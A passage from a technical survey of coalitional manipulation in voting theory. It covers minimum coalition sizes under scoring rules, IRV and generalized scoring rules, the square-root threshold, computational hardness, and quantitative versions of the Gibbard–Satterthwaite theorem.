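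Chamberlin compared four rules under IC, using only profiles that were manipulable under all of them. With 1,000 voters, the smallest successful coalition averaged 15.4 voters for Borda, 12.4 for plurality, 11.6 for Coombs and 5.9 for IRV. With 21 voters the order was less clear, though IRV was again lowest. IRV is seldom manipulable, but when it is, a small coalition is enough.

Pritchard and Slinko found that no scoring rule has the largest average minimum coalition size. They had looked for one because they considered a rule better if manipulating it takes more voters. With three candidates, a scoring rule can give 1 point for first place, 1 − p for second and 0 for third. As p shrinks towards zero, the rule approaches veto and the average minimum, divided by √n, grows without limit, but it is finite for veto itself, where p = 0.

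The cause is the profiles in which the runner-up, B, scores below average. Under veto no coalition can manipulate these, so the average excludes them. Under a rule that is only close to veto, a coalition can, but it needs voters who rank C over B over A, and each of them can raise B by only p points. If p is 0.01, the coalition needs about 33 extra voters for every point by which A's lead over B exceeds B's lead over C. The measure is a poor guide because it ranks a rule that is almost impossible to manipulate in half of all cases above veto, which is impossible to manipulate in those cases. Pritchard and Slinko called this conclusion absurd.

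They instead proposed the threshold coalition size, which is the winner's margin over the runner-up divided by the most points one willing voter could take off that margin. It is a lower bound on the size of a successful coalition, because a third candidate may win instead. In one of their examples, six voters use Borda with 1, ½ and 0 points, and B leads with 3.5 points to A's 3 and C's 2.5. Two voters who rank A over B over C move B to the bottom. That puts A ahead of B but elects C, the candidate they like least.

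For plurality, Borda and approval of a fixed number of candidates below m − 1, this problem disappears in large IC electorates, and the threshold size and the minimum size agree to within about one voter. Both averages are then a constant times √n. The constant is the average gap between the two highest scores, measured in units of √n, divided by the most that one voter can take off it. Some of Pritchard and Slinko's values are:

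| Rule | m = 3 | m = 4 | m = 5 | m = 6 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0.488 | 0.366 | 0.299 | 0.255 | 0.170 |
| Borda | 0.846 | 0.472 | 0.352 | 0.292 | 0.203 |
| Approval of ⌊m/2⌋ candidates | 0.488 | 0.423 | 0.366 | 0.343 | 0.284 |

With a million voters and three candidates, the smallest successful coalition thus averages 488 voters under plurality and 846 under Borda. Pritchard and Slinko proved that Borda has the largest constant of any scoring rule for m = 3 and m = 4. For m ≥ 5, the rule with the largest constant gives one point to each of a voter's top m/2 candidates (rounded down).

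With three candidates the proof is short. Let α be the smaller of the two steps between the scores for first, second and third place, with the steps scaled to add up to 1. The square of the constant is then proportional to 1 + α/(1 − α)², which increases with α and is therefore largest at α = ½, the Borda rule. Borda does best because one voter can take only half a point off the margin. With m candidates, a Borda voter can take off (m − 2)/(m − 1) of a point, which soon gets close to the full point a plurality voter can take off as m grows. The best rule is then the one whose totals vary most.

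Pritchard and Slinko doubted that anyone would adopt the rule that performs best when there are many candidates. They thought it more realistic to have each voter approve three candidates, because voters in an experiment during a French presidential election with 16 candidates approved three on average when they could approve as many as they liked. That rule does better than Borda from five candidates until there are 28.

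Their constants for three candidates predict 15.4 for plurality and 26.8 for Borda among 1,000 voters, well above Chamberlin's 12.4 and 15.4. They suggested that Chamberlin's selection of profiles, about 30% of the total, favoured close elections. The simulation may instead have had four candidates, not the three they describe. The constants for four candidates give 11.6 and 14.9, which are much closer to Chamberlin's results. The 30% would also be too high for three candidates, because IRV was one of the four rules and is then manipulable in only about 17% of large IC electorates.

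### The linear program

The average coalition size does not show how much the size varies from one election to the next. Pritchard and Wilson's *Asymptotics of the minimum manipulating coalition size for positional voting rules* (2009) gives the whole distribution for any scoring rule under IC. Their earlier paper, *Exact results on manipulability of positional voting rules*, gives exact conditions for three candidates and an algorithm for the minimum size.

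Finding the smallest successful coalition means choosing, for each of the m! rankings, how many voters to recruit and how many of them should cast each possible false ballot. These must be whole numbers, and one cannot recruit more voters from a ranking than hold it. Pritchard and Wilson show that in large electorates one can ignore both restrictions, since a coalition needs only about √n members and every ranking has about n/m! supporters. In small electorates the restrictions matter. In one of their examples, eight voters give A, B and C Borda scores of 4.5, 4 and 3.5. Without the restrictions, a single recruit who ranks C over B over A would be enough, but no such voter exists. The smallest real coalition has two members, who bring C level with A.

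The coalition need only consider electing the runner-up, and its most useful recruits are voters who rank the runner-up immediately above the winner. It then only has to close the gap between the two and raise the runner-up's score to at least the average. Meeting the second requirement ensures that the members can fill in their false ballots in a way that keeps every other candidate from overtaking the runner-up.

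Borda with three candidates shows how this works. Let A be the winner and B the runner-up, with scores a and b, and give 1, ½ and 0 points for the three places, so that the average score is n/2. The useful recruits are x voters who rank B over A over C, each of whom can lower A by half a point, and y voters who rank C over B over A, each of whom can raise B by half a point. The task is to minimise x + y subject to

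- x/2 + y/2 ≥ a − b (B catches A);
- y/2 ≥ n/2 − b (B reaches the average).

Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value. After a change of variables, the dual here is to maximise λ(a − n/2) + μ(n/2 − b) subject to λ ≤ 2, μ ≤ 2 and 0 ≤ λ ≤ μ. These constraints describe a triangle with corners (0, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2), and a linear function on a triangle reaches its maximum at a corner. The values at the corners are 0, n − 2b and 2(a − b). The last is the largest because the winner's score a is above the average n/2. The minimum coalition size is therefore 2(a − b), up to a constant that does not grow with n.

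Suppose 10,000 voters give A 5,030 points, B 4,990 and C 4,980. A leads B by 40 points, so a coalition trying to elect B needs 2 × 40 = 80 members. Since B is 10 points below the average, at least 20 members must rank C over B over A. With exactly 20 of these and 60 who rank B over A over C, all three candidates finish on 5,000. Using more of the first kind puts C behind the other two.

The dual has only two variables however many candidates there are, and its constraints depend on the rule but not on the votes. Only the scores a and b are random, and for large n they follow a normal distribution. For Borda with three candidates, the minimum coalition size divided by √n behaves in the limit like the gap between the largest and second-largest of three independent standard normal variables. For plurality it is the same gap divided by √3. Veto has the plurality distribution when the runner-up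 is above the average, and is infinite otherwise. Evaluating these limits for a million voters gives the probability that a coalition of at most a given size can manipulate:

| Coalition size | Share of voters | Plurality | Borda | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 14% | 8% | 13% |
| 500 | 0.05% | 60% | 38% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 89% | 66% | 50% |
| 2,000 | 0.2% | 99.8% | 93% | 50% |

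The probability that a small coalition of k voters can manipulate the result is about 1.47k/√n for plurality and 0.85k/√n for Borda. The constants match those calculated directly for a single voter. Manipulation goes from almost never possible to almost always possible as the coalition grows from a small to a large multiple of √n. Later theorems extended this pattern to many other rules and distributions.

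Pritchard and Wilson say that one rule dominates another if it is no more manipulable at any coalition size. Plurality is always dominated by other rules, including Borda and veto, and no rule dominates veto. Borda is undominated with three or four candidates, but when the number of candidates m is five or more, approval of ⌊m/2⌋ candidates dominates it. With five candidates, however, the common rules are about equally manipulable. With many candidates, the comparison depends on IC's assumption that all candidates are about equally popular, which Pritchard and Wilson concede may not be convincing.

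Coalition size also doesn't measure the effort of finding the members. Reyhani and colleagues imagine an organiser who knows how many voters hold each ranking but not which voters hold it. The organiser interviews voters in random order until they have found a manipulating coalition. With 32 voters under IC, the smallest manipulating coalition in manipulable profiles averages 2.2 voters for plurality and 3.9 for Borda, but the average number of interviews is 11.9 for both.

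The result is similar in large electorates. With three candidates, only one ranking in six is useful to the organiser under plurality, so the search takes about six interviews per member, or 2.9√n in total on average. Under Borda, two rankings in six are useful, and the search takes about 2.5√n interviews. Borda needs a larger coalition than plurality, but the organiser would find its members with slightly fewer interviews.

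## The square-root threshold for coalition size (2007–2013)

The theorems so far count a profile as manipulable whenever a useful false ballot exists. Computer scientists asked whether anyone could find that ballot. Faliszewski and Procaccia (2010), in *AI's War on Manipulation*, trace the question to Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, who suggested in 1989 that a rule manipulable in principle might still be safe in practice if working out a manipulation takes too long. Computer scientists arrived at the square-root threshold by testing this idea, which required finding out which elections make manipulation hard to compute and how often they occur.

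### Manipulation as a computing problem

The usual standard of difficulty is NP-hardness. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time bounded by a power of the problem's size. Under scoring rules and Copeland, the problem is easy for a single voter, who puts the favourite first and then fills each later place with any candidate who can go there without beating the favourite. If no candidate fits, manipulation is impossible. But Bartholdi and Orlin proved in 1991 that manipulating IRV is NP-hard even for one voter, if the number of candidates can grow.

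With a fixed number of candidates, this protection disappears. Only the tally of the coalition's ballots matters, and 100 members voting on three candidates can produce about 97 million tallies, few enough for a computer to try one by one. That number grows as the fifth power of the coalition's size. The problem becomes hard again if votes carry different weights, as at a shareholders' meeting, because it then matters which member casts which ballot. *Where Are the Hard Manipulation Problems?* (Walsh, 2011) collects the known results for a coalition that wants to elect a given candidate. "Hard" here means NP-complete, and "easy" means solvable in polynomial time.

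| Rule | Unweighted votes, any number of candidates | Weighted votes, 3 candidates | Weighted votes, 4 or more candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| Veto | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| Two-round | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| Borda | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| IRV | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Copeland | Hard | Easy | Hard |

All these results describe the worst case. An NP-hard problem has some difficult instances, but they may be very rare. Faliszewski and Procaccia give the example of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums, which is NP-hard but easy to solve unless the numbers are enormous.

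### Coalitions much smaller or larger than √n

In this literature, the coalition is a given group of k voters who know how the other n voters have voted and want a particular candidate to win. The members' own preferences play no part. In Kim and Roush's theorem and in Pritchard and Wilson's, one could instead pick the members after seeing everyone's ranking, but all of them had to prefer the new winner.

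In *Average-Case Tractability of Manipulation in Voting via the Fraction of Manipulators*, Procaccia and Rosenschein (2007) proved two theorems about this problem for positional scoring rules with a fixed number of candidates. They call an election closed if the coalition cannot change the winner however it votes, and open otherwise.

The first theorem shows that, for coalitions of o(√n) voters, the probability that the election is closed tends to 1. It assumes that the voters outside the coalition vote independently and that, for each of them and each pair of candidates, the difference between the points the voter gives the two has a variance above some fixed positive constant. Unlike in Peleg's theorem, voters need not share a distribution. The proof uses the near-tie argument again to show that the probability of an open election is O(k/√n) for a coalition of k voters. The same argument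 works if the variances only add up to at least a fixed multiple of n, so a good part of the electorate could have fixed votes.

The second theorem covers coalitions that are ω(√n) but o(n), and it requires all the outside voters to draw from the same distribution. If one candidate has the highest expected score, the election is almost surely closed and that candidate wins. If two or more candidates tie for the highest expected score, the coalition can almost surely elect any one of them, but nobody else. Its members all rank their chosen candidate first and take turns ranking each rival last. That candidate then gains on every rival by an amount proportional to the coalition's size k, while the random gaps between the leading candidates are only of order √n. The probability of failure is at most of order e^(−dk²/n) for some constant d.

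People often shorten this to "a coalition much larger than √n succeeds", which leaves out an important condition. Procaccia and Rosenschein's main example is a distribution due to Condorcet, in which there is a "correct" ranking and a voter's ranking is more likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the correct order. A parameter q sets the strength of this tendency, and q = 1/2 gives IC. With q = 0.51 and three candidates, a voter ranks each candidate first with probability 34.7%, 33.3% and 32.0%, respectively. Among a million voters under plurality, the first candidate's expected lead over the second is about 13,600 votes, with a standard deviation of about 820. A coalition of 5,000 voters, five times √n, is almost certainly too small to overcome that lead.

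Procaccia and Rosenschein turned the two theorems into a procedure for deciding whether a coalition can succeed:

- If k is o(√n), fill in the coalition's ballots arbitrarily and see who wins.
- If k is ω(√n) and o(n), answer yes when the favourite has the highest expected score, alone or jointly, and no otherwise.
- If k is of order √n, or at least of order n, give no answer.

As stated, the square-root threshold cannot be applied to a single election, because o(√n) describes how coalition size grows over a sequence of elections. Forty manipulators among 10,000 voters are neither o(√n) nor ω(√n). Anyone applying the threshold to one election would have to choose a cut-off, and the error rate would depend on constants that the theorems leave out. Procaccia and Rosenschein set aside coalitions of order n, arguing that such large coalitions can usually get the result they want, but a coalition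 of 5% of the voters is of order n and cannot overturn a 20-point lead.

They also argued that weights make no difference, because their conditions depend only on the coalition's total weight. That is right for closed elections. But the second theorem relies on members taking turns, and under veto, a member who holds all the coalition's weight can veto only one rival. This gap matters for the computational question because weights are what make manipulation hard when the number of candidates is fixed.

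### Generalized scoring rules

Procaccia and Rosenschein expected their results to hold for the other important rules too. Xia and Conitzer proved this in *Generalized Scoring Rules and the Frequency of Coalitional Manipulability* (2008), which introduced a class broad enough to treat nearly all of them together. A generalized scoring rule consists of two functions:

1. f turns each ranking into a list of K numbers, where K does not depend on n.
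2. Adding up the lists for all the ballots gives K totals.
3. g picks the winner from the order of the K totals alone, including any ties among them.

The K numbers need not correspond to candidates. The function g can use the order of the totals, but not the differences between them. For plurality, K is m, f gives one point to the top candidate, and g picks the candidate with the largest total. For IRV with three candidates, nine numbers are enough. Three record who is first on the ballot, and the other six record who is ahead in each possible final. The last row below adds up McCune and Wilson's 19 ballots, with the number of ballots for each ranking in brackets.

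| Ranking | A first | B first | C first | A over B | B over A | A over C | C over A | B over C | C over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (6) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A, C, B (0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A, C (0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B, C, A (8) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C, A, B (4) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
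| C, B, A (1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 8 | 5 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 13 | 14 | 5 |

The function g first compares the three totals on the left and eliminates C, whose total is the smallest. It then compares the totals for a final between A and B, which are 10 for A and 9 for B, and elects A. With m candidates, the same construction needs one number for each candidate in each group of two or more who might still be in the race. That makes m·2^(m−1) − m numbers, or 28 for four candidates and 5,110 for ten, regardless of the number of voters.

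Generalized scoring rules can also be described geometrically. The shares of the six rankings are a point in the simplex used for the IAC calculations, and a tie between two totals, such as A and C having equally many first places, is a linear equation in those shares. Each equation defines a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the simplex. The hyperplanes divide the simplex into finitely many regions, and the winner is the same throughout each region. Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2012) proved in *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* that the generalized scoring rules are exactly the rules that finitely many hyperplanes define in this way.

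Three-candidate IRV needs six hyperplanes, three for ties in first places and three for ties in the finals. All six pass through the point where every ranking has a share of 1/6, which is the expected profile under IC. Random variation puts the actual shares at a distance of order 1/√n from this point. Changing k ballots moves the shares by at most 2k/n, measured as the sum of the changes in all six. The two distances are comparable when k is of order √n. The same argument explains the square root for every rule in the class. If the expected profile instead lies well inside a region, the coalition has to cross a fixed distance, which takes a number of votes proportional to n.

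Besides the scoring rules, the class of generalized scoring rules includes IRV, the two-round rule, Maximin, Copeland, Coombs and several others. Three-way Copeland ties fill a whole region of the simplex, and Copeland qualifies only if it elects the same candidate throughout that region. The version that Reyhani and colleagues studied breaks ties at random, so it is not a generalized scoring rule.

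Some restriction of this kind is necessary. Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz describe a rule that numbers the candidates from 1 to m, adds the numbers of the voters' first choices, divides by m, and elects the candidate whose number matches the remainder. The rule treats all voters equally, yet any single voter can always elect any candidate. No finite set of hyperplanes can describe this rule or Baharad and Neeman's parity rule, because their winners change too often.

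### Which rules belong to the class

In 2008 Xia and Conitzer showed by examples that the common rules belong to the class, which left open whether some other natural rule might fall outside their theorem. A year later, in *Finite Local Consistency Characterizes Generalized Scoring Rules*, they identified the class by two properties. The first is anonymity, meaning that it doesn't matter who cast which ballot.

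The second property is a weak form of consistency. A rule is consistent if a candidate who wins in each of two separate electorates always wins when the electorates are combined. Scoring rules with a fixed tie-break are consistent, but IRV is not. Suppose a district of 13 voters has four who put A first, six who put B first, and three who rank C over A over B. C is eliminated and A beats B by 7 to 6. A second district has the same votes with B and C swapped, so B is eliminated and A beats C by 7 to 6. In the combined electorate, A has eight first places while B and C have nine each, so A is eliminated first.

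A rule is finitely locally consistent if one can sort all profiles into a finite number of groups so that, whenever two profiles in the same group have the same winner, the combined profile belongs to that group and has that winner too. For IRV with three candidates, three groups are enough, one for each candidate who could be eliminated first. If C comes last in two districts, C also comes last in the two together, and a candidate who wins the runoff in both wins the combined runoff. The two districts above both elected A but eliminated different candidates first, so they belong to different groups.

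Xia and Conitzer proved that the generalized scoring rules are exactly the rules that are anonymous and finitely locally consistent. Any such rule is also homogeneous, which means that replacing every voter with the same number of identical copies never changes the winner.

Dodgson's rule is not homogeneous, so it lies outside the class. It elects the candidate who needs the fewest swaps of neighbouring names on the ballots to become the Condorcet winner. Each useful swap changes a head-to-head margin by two votes. A candidate who loses one contest by a single vote needs one swap, but with three copies of every voter the candidate loses by three votes and needs only two swaps. Because of this rounding, copying every voter the same number of times can change the winner.

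The rounding in Dodgson's rule may not matter much in large electorates. Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz extended their results to rules that agree with a hyperplane rule except at distances of o(1/√n) from its boundaries. Dodgson's rule is probably one of these, since with a fixed number of candidates the rounding should change each candidate's score by only a bounded number of swaps.

### The 2008 theorem

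Xia and Conitzer (2008) give a rate for coalition sizes on each side of √n under generalized scoring rules. They assume that votes are drawn independently from one distribution that gives every ranking a positive probability.

- If the coalition has O(n^p) members for some p below 1/2, the probability that it can change the result is O(n^(p − 1/2)).
- If it has Ω(n^p) members for some p above 1/2, but o(n), the probability that it can elect any candidate who could win under the rule is 1 − O(e^(−Ω(n^(2p−1)))).

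The second result needs further conditions on the rule and the distribution. The common rules satisfy these conditions under IC, but a distribution that clearly favours one candidate does not satisfy them, for the same reason as in Procaccia and Rosenschein's second theorem.

With p = 0.4, just below the threshold, the first bound falls as slowly as it did for Slinko's scoring rules, and success remains quite likely even in very large electorates. With p = 0.6, just above it, a coalition has about 250 members among 10,000 voters and about 4,000 among a million. The factor e^(−n^(2p−1)) falls from about 0.002 to about 0.0000001, so failure quickly becomes negligible.

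*Where are the really hard manipulation problems?* (Walsh, 2009) restates the first bound as O(1/√n), which is correct only if the coalition size k is bounded, because the probability grows with k.

### Coalitions of c√n voters

Neither theorem covers a coalition of c√n members for a fixed number c. Procaccia and Rosenschein called this case wide open and thought that any distribution on which manipulation is usually hard would be found there.

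Walsh studied the threshold by simulation, starting with the veto rule. In each election, n voters (between 36 and 196) vetoed one of three candidates at random, with weights drawn uniformly from a range up to 256, and a coalition of k voters then tried to elect a chosen candidate. Walsh ran 10,000 elections for each point on the curves of the candidate's chance of winning. With no coalition, the chosen candidate wins a third of the time. The curves for different electorate sizes coincide when plotted against k/√n, and Walsh fitted them with 1 − (2/3)e^(−k/√n). Larger weights, and weights from a normal distribution, gave the same curve.

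That formula is only a convenient description, since the limit does not have an exponential form. For coalitions of 0.5√n, √n and 2√n members, the formula gives 60%, 75% and 91%, while a normal approximation to the same elections gives about 54%, 70% and 89%.

For IRV, Walsh tested coalitions whose members all cast the same ballot, in elections with equal numbers of candidates and outside voters, from 4 to 64 of each. A coalition of about √n members could elect a randomly chosen candidate roughly half the time. Here too the probability rose gradually as the coalition grew, and the rise was no steeper in larger elections. The theorems do not cover these experiments, because the number of candidates grew with the electorate. Requiring identical ballots also understates what a coalition can do.

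Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz proved that this gradual rise is general. They assume that voters draw their rankings independently from one distribution, that every ranking has at least some fixed positive probability, and that every candidate wins with at least some fixed positive probability for every n. The last assumption rules out a clear favourite. They distinguish coalitions specified in advance from those chosen after the votes are known. They also distinguish the power to change the winner from the power to elect any candidate.

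Their first theorem requires only anonymity, and shows that for large enough c a coalition specified in advance can elect any candidate with probability as close to 1 as one likes. The proof first bounds the number of ballots that must be changed to make A win. Changing one ballot alters this number by at most one, so it almost always stays within a multiple of √n of its average. Since A already wins in a fixed proportion of profiles, where the number is zero, the average is at most of order √n. A coalition whose size is a large enough multiple of √n then almost certainly contains enough voters of every ranking to make the required changes by itself.

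The constant from this proof is far too large to be useful. For three candidates under IC and a success probability of 95%, c ≈ 464, which means a coalition of 464,000 in an electorate of a million. Under plurality, a coalition of about 1.9√n, or 1,900 voters, is enough if all its members vote for their chosen candidate.

The second theorem covers the generalized scoring rules. As n grows, each of the four probabilities approaches a limit that is strictly between 0 and 1 for every positive c. The limit has a continuous, bounded derivative as a function of c, so it has no jumps. For small c, the probability that some coalition can change the winner is at most a constant times c. The proof magnifies the simplex around the expected profile by a factor of √n. The random shares then follow a normal distribution, the hyperplanes through the expected profile stay in place, and all the others move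 off to infinity. The probability that some coalition can change the winner becomes the normal probability of lying within a distance 2c of a boundary, a region that grows steadily with c.

With two candidates one can work out the limit exactly. Suppose n outside voters each choose between A and B by tossing a fair coin. The lead of one candidate over the other is about √n·Z, where Z has a standard normal distribution. A coalition of c√n members voting as a block can elect either candidate if the lead is no larger than c√n. The limiting probability is therefore

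P(|Z| ≤ c) = 2Φ(c) − 1,

where Φ(c) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below c. If one instead picks the coalition after seeing the ballots, one can choose only supporters of the leader. Each member who switches then closes the gap by two votes, and the probability is 2Φ(2c) − 1.

| c | Members among 10,000 voters | Members among 1,000,000 voters | Coalition fixed in advance | Coalition chosen afterwards |
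|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 500 | 38% | 68% |
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 68% | 95% |
| 2 | 200 | 2,000 | 95% | 99.99% |

The slope of 2Φ(c) − 1 is greatest at c = 0, where it is about 0.8. So with a million voters, adding 100 members to a fixed coalition raises its chances by at most eight percentage points.

This example also shows a limit of the approach, which measures a coalition's power to change the result but not whether its members would want to. With two candidates, no voter has a reason to lie, so the 68% in the first column is just the probability that the coalition holds the balance of power. With three or more candidates, the probabilities still measure that power, and manipulation by voters who truly prefer the new winner can only be less frequent.

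### What the smooth rise implies about hardness

Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz suggest, by analogy with other computing problems, that manipulation is probably easy to compute in practice even for coalitions of order √n. In 3-satisfiability, the task is to find values for variables that make a list of three-part logical conditions true. As the number of conditions per variable increases, the probability that a random instance has a solution drops from almost 1 to almost 0. This drop becomes sharper as the problems grow, and the hardest instances are concentrated around it. Problems with a gradual transition, such as deciding whether two colours are enough for a graph, tend to be easy.

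Nobody has proved the observed link between how sharp a transition is and how hard the problem is. Satisfiability with two-part conditions (2-SAT) has a sharp transition but is easy. Walsh points out that in the search for a route that visits every point of a random network once, the transition does not coincide with hard instances. The theorem also covers only unweighted votes and a fixed number of candidates, where trying every tally takes polynomial time however the probability behaves. It does not cover the cases that are hard in the worst case, which have weighted votes or many candidates.

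Walsh's running times are more direct evidence. Under veto with three candidates, the coalition must divide its weights between the two rivals so that each has at least as many vetoes as the favourite. This is the number-splitting problem that Faliszewski and Procaccia used as their example. A coalition of thirty members with weights of up to 256 can divide those weights in about a billion ways, but the total weight is at most 7,680, so many divisions reach almost any given target. In the experiments, a standard algorithm settled nearly every election without backtracking, including those with a coalition near the critical size.

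Hard cases require weights with about as many binary digits as the coalition has members. For 1,000 members, the critical size among a million voters, the weights would be about 300 decimal digits long. The coalition's total weight must also be almost exactly what it needs. Walsh estimated heuristically that this has probability of order 1/(√k·2^k) for a coalition of k members. Trying every division of the coalition takes about 2^k steps, so such cases add little to the average running time.

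Walsh constructed veto elections that are computationally hard to manipulate. All the outside voters veto the coalition's favourite, and the coalition has exactly twice their total weight, so it can win only by dividing its members into two groups of equal weight. The search time rises steeply when the weights have enough digits. But a single outside voter who vetoes at random, with a weight similar to the members', makes the problem easy again.

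For IRV the difficulty comes from the number of candidates. Walsh's improved search took about three minutes on average to decide whether one voter could manipulate an election with 128 voters and 128 candidates. An earlier algorithm took almost two hours, and its theoretical worst case is more than 10²⁶ steps. Elections resampled from real ballots gave similar results, although the two sources had only ten ballots each. One set came from teams of scientists ranking spacecraft trajectories for NASA, and the other from a university hiring committee.

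All these experiments assume that the coalition knows every other ballot. Faliszewski and Procaccia defend this assumption for proving hardness, because manipulation that is hard with full information is at least as hard without it. The assumption weakens evidence that manipulation is easy, because real coalitions know less and may find it harder.

The margin of victory is the smallest number of ballots whose change would alter the winner, so the probability that some coalition of c√n voters can change the winner is also the probability that this margin is at most c√n. Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz note that officials need to know the margin when they audit an election for software or hardware faults, so it helps them if the margin is easy to compute.

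## A lower bound for almost every voting rule (2008–2015)

Under IC, the probability that a single voter can manipulate a familiar rule falls at least as fast as 1/√n, and under a cleverly designed rule it might fall far faster. If it were 2⁻ⁿ, then even with 100 voters a manipulable profile would turn up about once in 10³⁰ elections, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem would hardly matter in practice. In 2008 Ehud Friedgut, Gil Kalai and Noam Nisan published the first general result against this possibility. They conjectured that under any reasonable rule the probability is at least some polynomial in 1/n and 1/m, and so not exponentially small.

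### Distance from the non-manipulable rules

The word "reasonable" needs a definition, because some artificial rules can almost never be manipulated. Suppose voter 1's favourite wins unless all the other voters submit the same ranking, in which case their favourite wins. No voter is a dictator and any candidate can win, so by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem some voter can manipulate this rule in some profile. But voter 1 never gains by lying, and any other voter can change the winner only if all the remaining voters except voter 1 submit the same ranking. With 20 voters and three candidates, that happens in fewer than one in a trillion profiles.

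This rule is almost a dictatorship, since it elects a different winner from a dictatorship in about one profile in 150 trillion. The share of all profiles in which two rules elect different winners is called the distance between them. The distance of a rule from a family of rules is its distance from the nearest member.

The non-manipulable rules are of two kinds. Some elect one particular voter's favourite from a fixed list of alternatives. The others only ever elect one of two alternatives, and a voter can never hurt one of the two by moving it above the other. A rule is ε-far from this family if turning it into a member would require changing the winner in at least a share ε of profiles. For plurality with three candidates, ε is at least about 1/3, however large the electorate. In a large electorate, plurality disagrees with any given voter's favourite in nearly two-thirds of profiles,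 and limiting it to two possible winners would require changing the result in the third of profiles that the remaining candidate wins.

### Three alternatives

Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues gave the full version of the 2008 result in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011). A voter's manipulation power is the probability that, in a profile drawn under IC, replacing their ballot with a random one produces a winner they truly prefer. If a rule for three alternatives is ε-far from every dictatorship and from every rule with only two possible winners, the manipulation powers of all n voters add up to at least Cε⁶, where C does not depend on n.

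The bound improves to C′ε² if the rule is neutral, meaning that renaming the alternatives on every ballot renames the winner in the same way. With or without neutrality, a random lie by a random voter succeeds with probability at least of order 1/n, so at least that share of profiles is manipulable.

The bound on the sum has the best possible order, because the sum stays the same however many other people vote if a rule counts only the ballots of a fixed committee of three voters. For plurality among all n voters, the sum grows like √n.

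The proof builds on Arrow's theorem. If manipulation power is low, whether A or B wins depends very little on where voters place C. The proof then defines a collective preference between each pair of alternatives. Society prefers A to B if, among all profiles with the same individual preferences between A and B, A wins more often than B. When manipulation power is low, these collective preferences seldom form a cycle. Kalai had proved in 2002 that a neutral method of comparing pairs in this way must be close to a dictatorship or its reverse if it produces few cycles, and later work removed the neutrality assumption. The original voting rule must therefore be close to a dictatorship or to a rule with two possible winners.

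The constant in the general proof is so small that Friedgut and colleagues also give another bound, about 10⁻⁸ε⁶/n⁶, which is stronger for some values of n. They could not extend the first step, from low manipulation power to low dependence on alternative C, to four or more alternatives. Xia and Conitzer did so in a 2008 paper, but only for rules that satisfy five conditions, one of which is that adding one ballot of every possible ranking does not change the result. According to Friedgut and colleagues, all positional scoring rules, IRV, Copeland and Maximin satisfy these conditions, under which a random lie succeeds with probability at least of order 1/n for any fixed number of alternatives.

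### Why three regions must meet

Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, covered all neutral rules with four or more alternatives. If such a rule is ε-far from every dictatorship, the frequency of manipulability for one voter is at least

ε² / (10⁴ n³ m³⁰).

They first prove a simpler version, with the same power of n but a much worse dependence on m. Its proof is geometric and uses no Fourier analysis, unlike the proofs of the quantitative versions of Arrow's theorem.

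1. Treat each profile as a point, and link two points if they differ in one voter's ballot. The rule divides the points into regions, one for each winner. A voter can manipulate only where a link leads into another region, so every manipulable profile lies on a boundary.
2. The boundaries are large. Draw two profiles independently and turn one into the other by replacing one ballot at a time. The two winners often differ, so the winner must often change at one of the n steps, and some voter's step changes it with probability at least of order 1/n. Since the rule is far from a dictatorship, at least two voters have this much influence. Since it is neutral, all pairs of alternatives are alike. One can therefore find a voter whose ballot often decides between A and B, and another whose ballot often decides between C and D.
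3. Take a link that crosses from A to B and a link that crosses from C to D. Each link joins two profiles. Move the first pair of profiles towards the second by changing one voter's ballot at a time, in both profiles at once. On a first pass through the voters, each adopts the ballot needed at the end, except that A and B keep their original order. On a second pass, A and B change places where necessary, which does not affect the order of C and D.
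4. The winners in the pair are A and B at the start and C and D at the end, so they must change somewhere. Suppose a step on the first pass turns a win for A into a win for B. The voter who changed ballots ranks A and B in the same order before and after. If that voter prefers B, the change was a successful manipulation. If the voter prefers A, changing back would be one.
5. If no such step occurs, a third winner must appear. The two profiles before that step and the two after it then have at least three winners among them, although they differ in only two voters' ballots. Three regions meet here, much as a traveller following the border between two countries reaches a third country before any border that involves neither of the first two.
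6. Hold all the other ballots fixed. What remains is a two-voter election with at least three possible winners, and both ballots affect the result, so neither voter is a dictator. By the original Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, someone can manipulate this small election. The profile where that happens is also manipulable in the full election, and it differs from the meeting point in at most two ballots.

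The same argument handles changes on the second pass, working backwards from the end with C and D in place of A and B. If neither pass has a relevant change, the step between the passes joins an A–B pair directly to a C–D pair, which also brings at least three regions together.

The proof must also show that these routes do not all lead to the same few manipulable profiles. At any point on a route, most voters hold either their starting ballot or one that nearly determines their final ballot, so relatively few routes can pass through any one point. Dividing the number of routes by the most that can lead to one profile shows that the share of manipulable profiles is at least ε²/(2n³m⁶(m!)²). The two boundaries each contribute one factor of n to the denominator, and the length of the route, about 2n steps, contributes the third.

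Isaksson and colleagues removed the factorials by repeating the argument with links that only swap two neighbouring alternatives on a ballot. They suspected that the exponents could still be improved, and were unsure whether the frequency has to fall as m grows.

### Dropping neutrality

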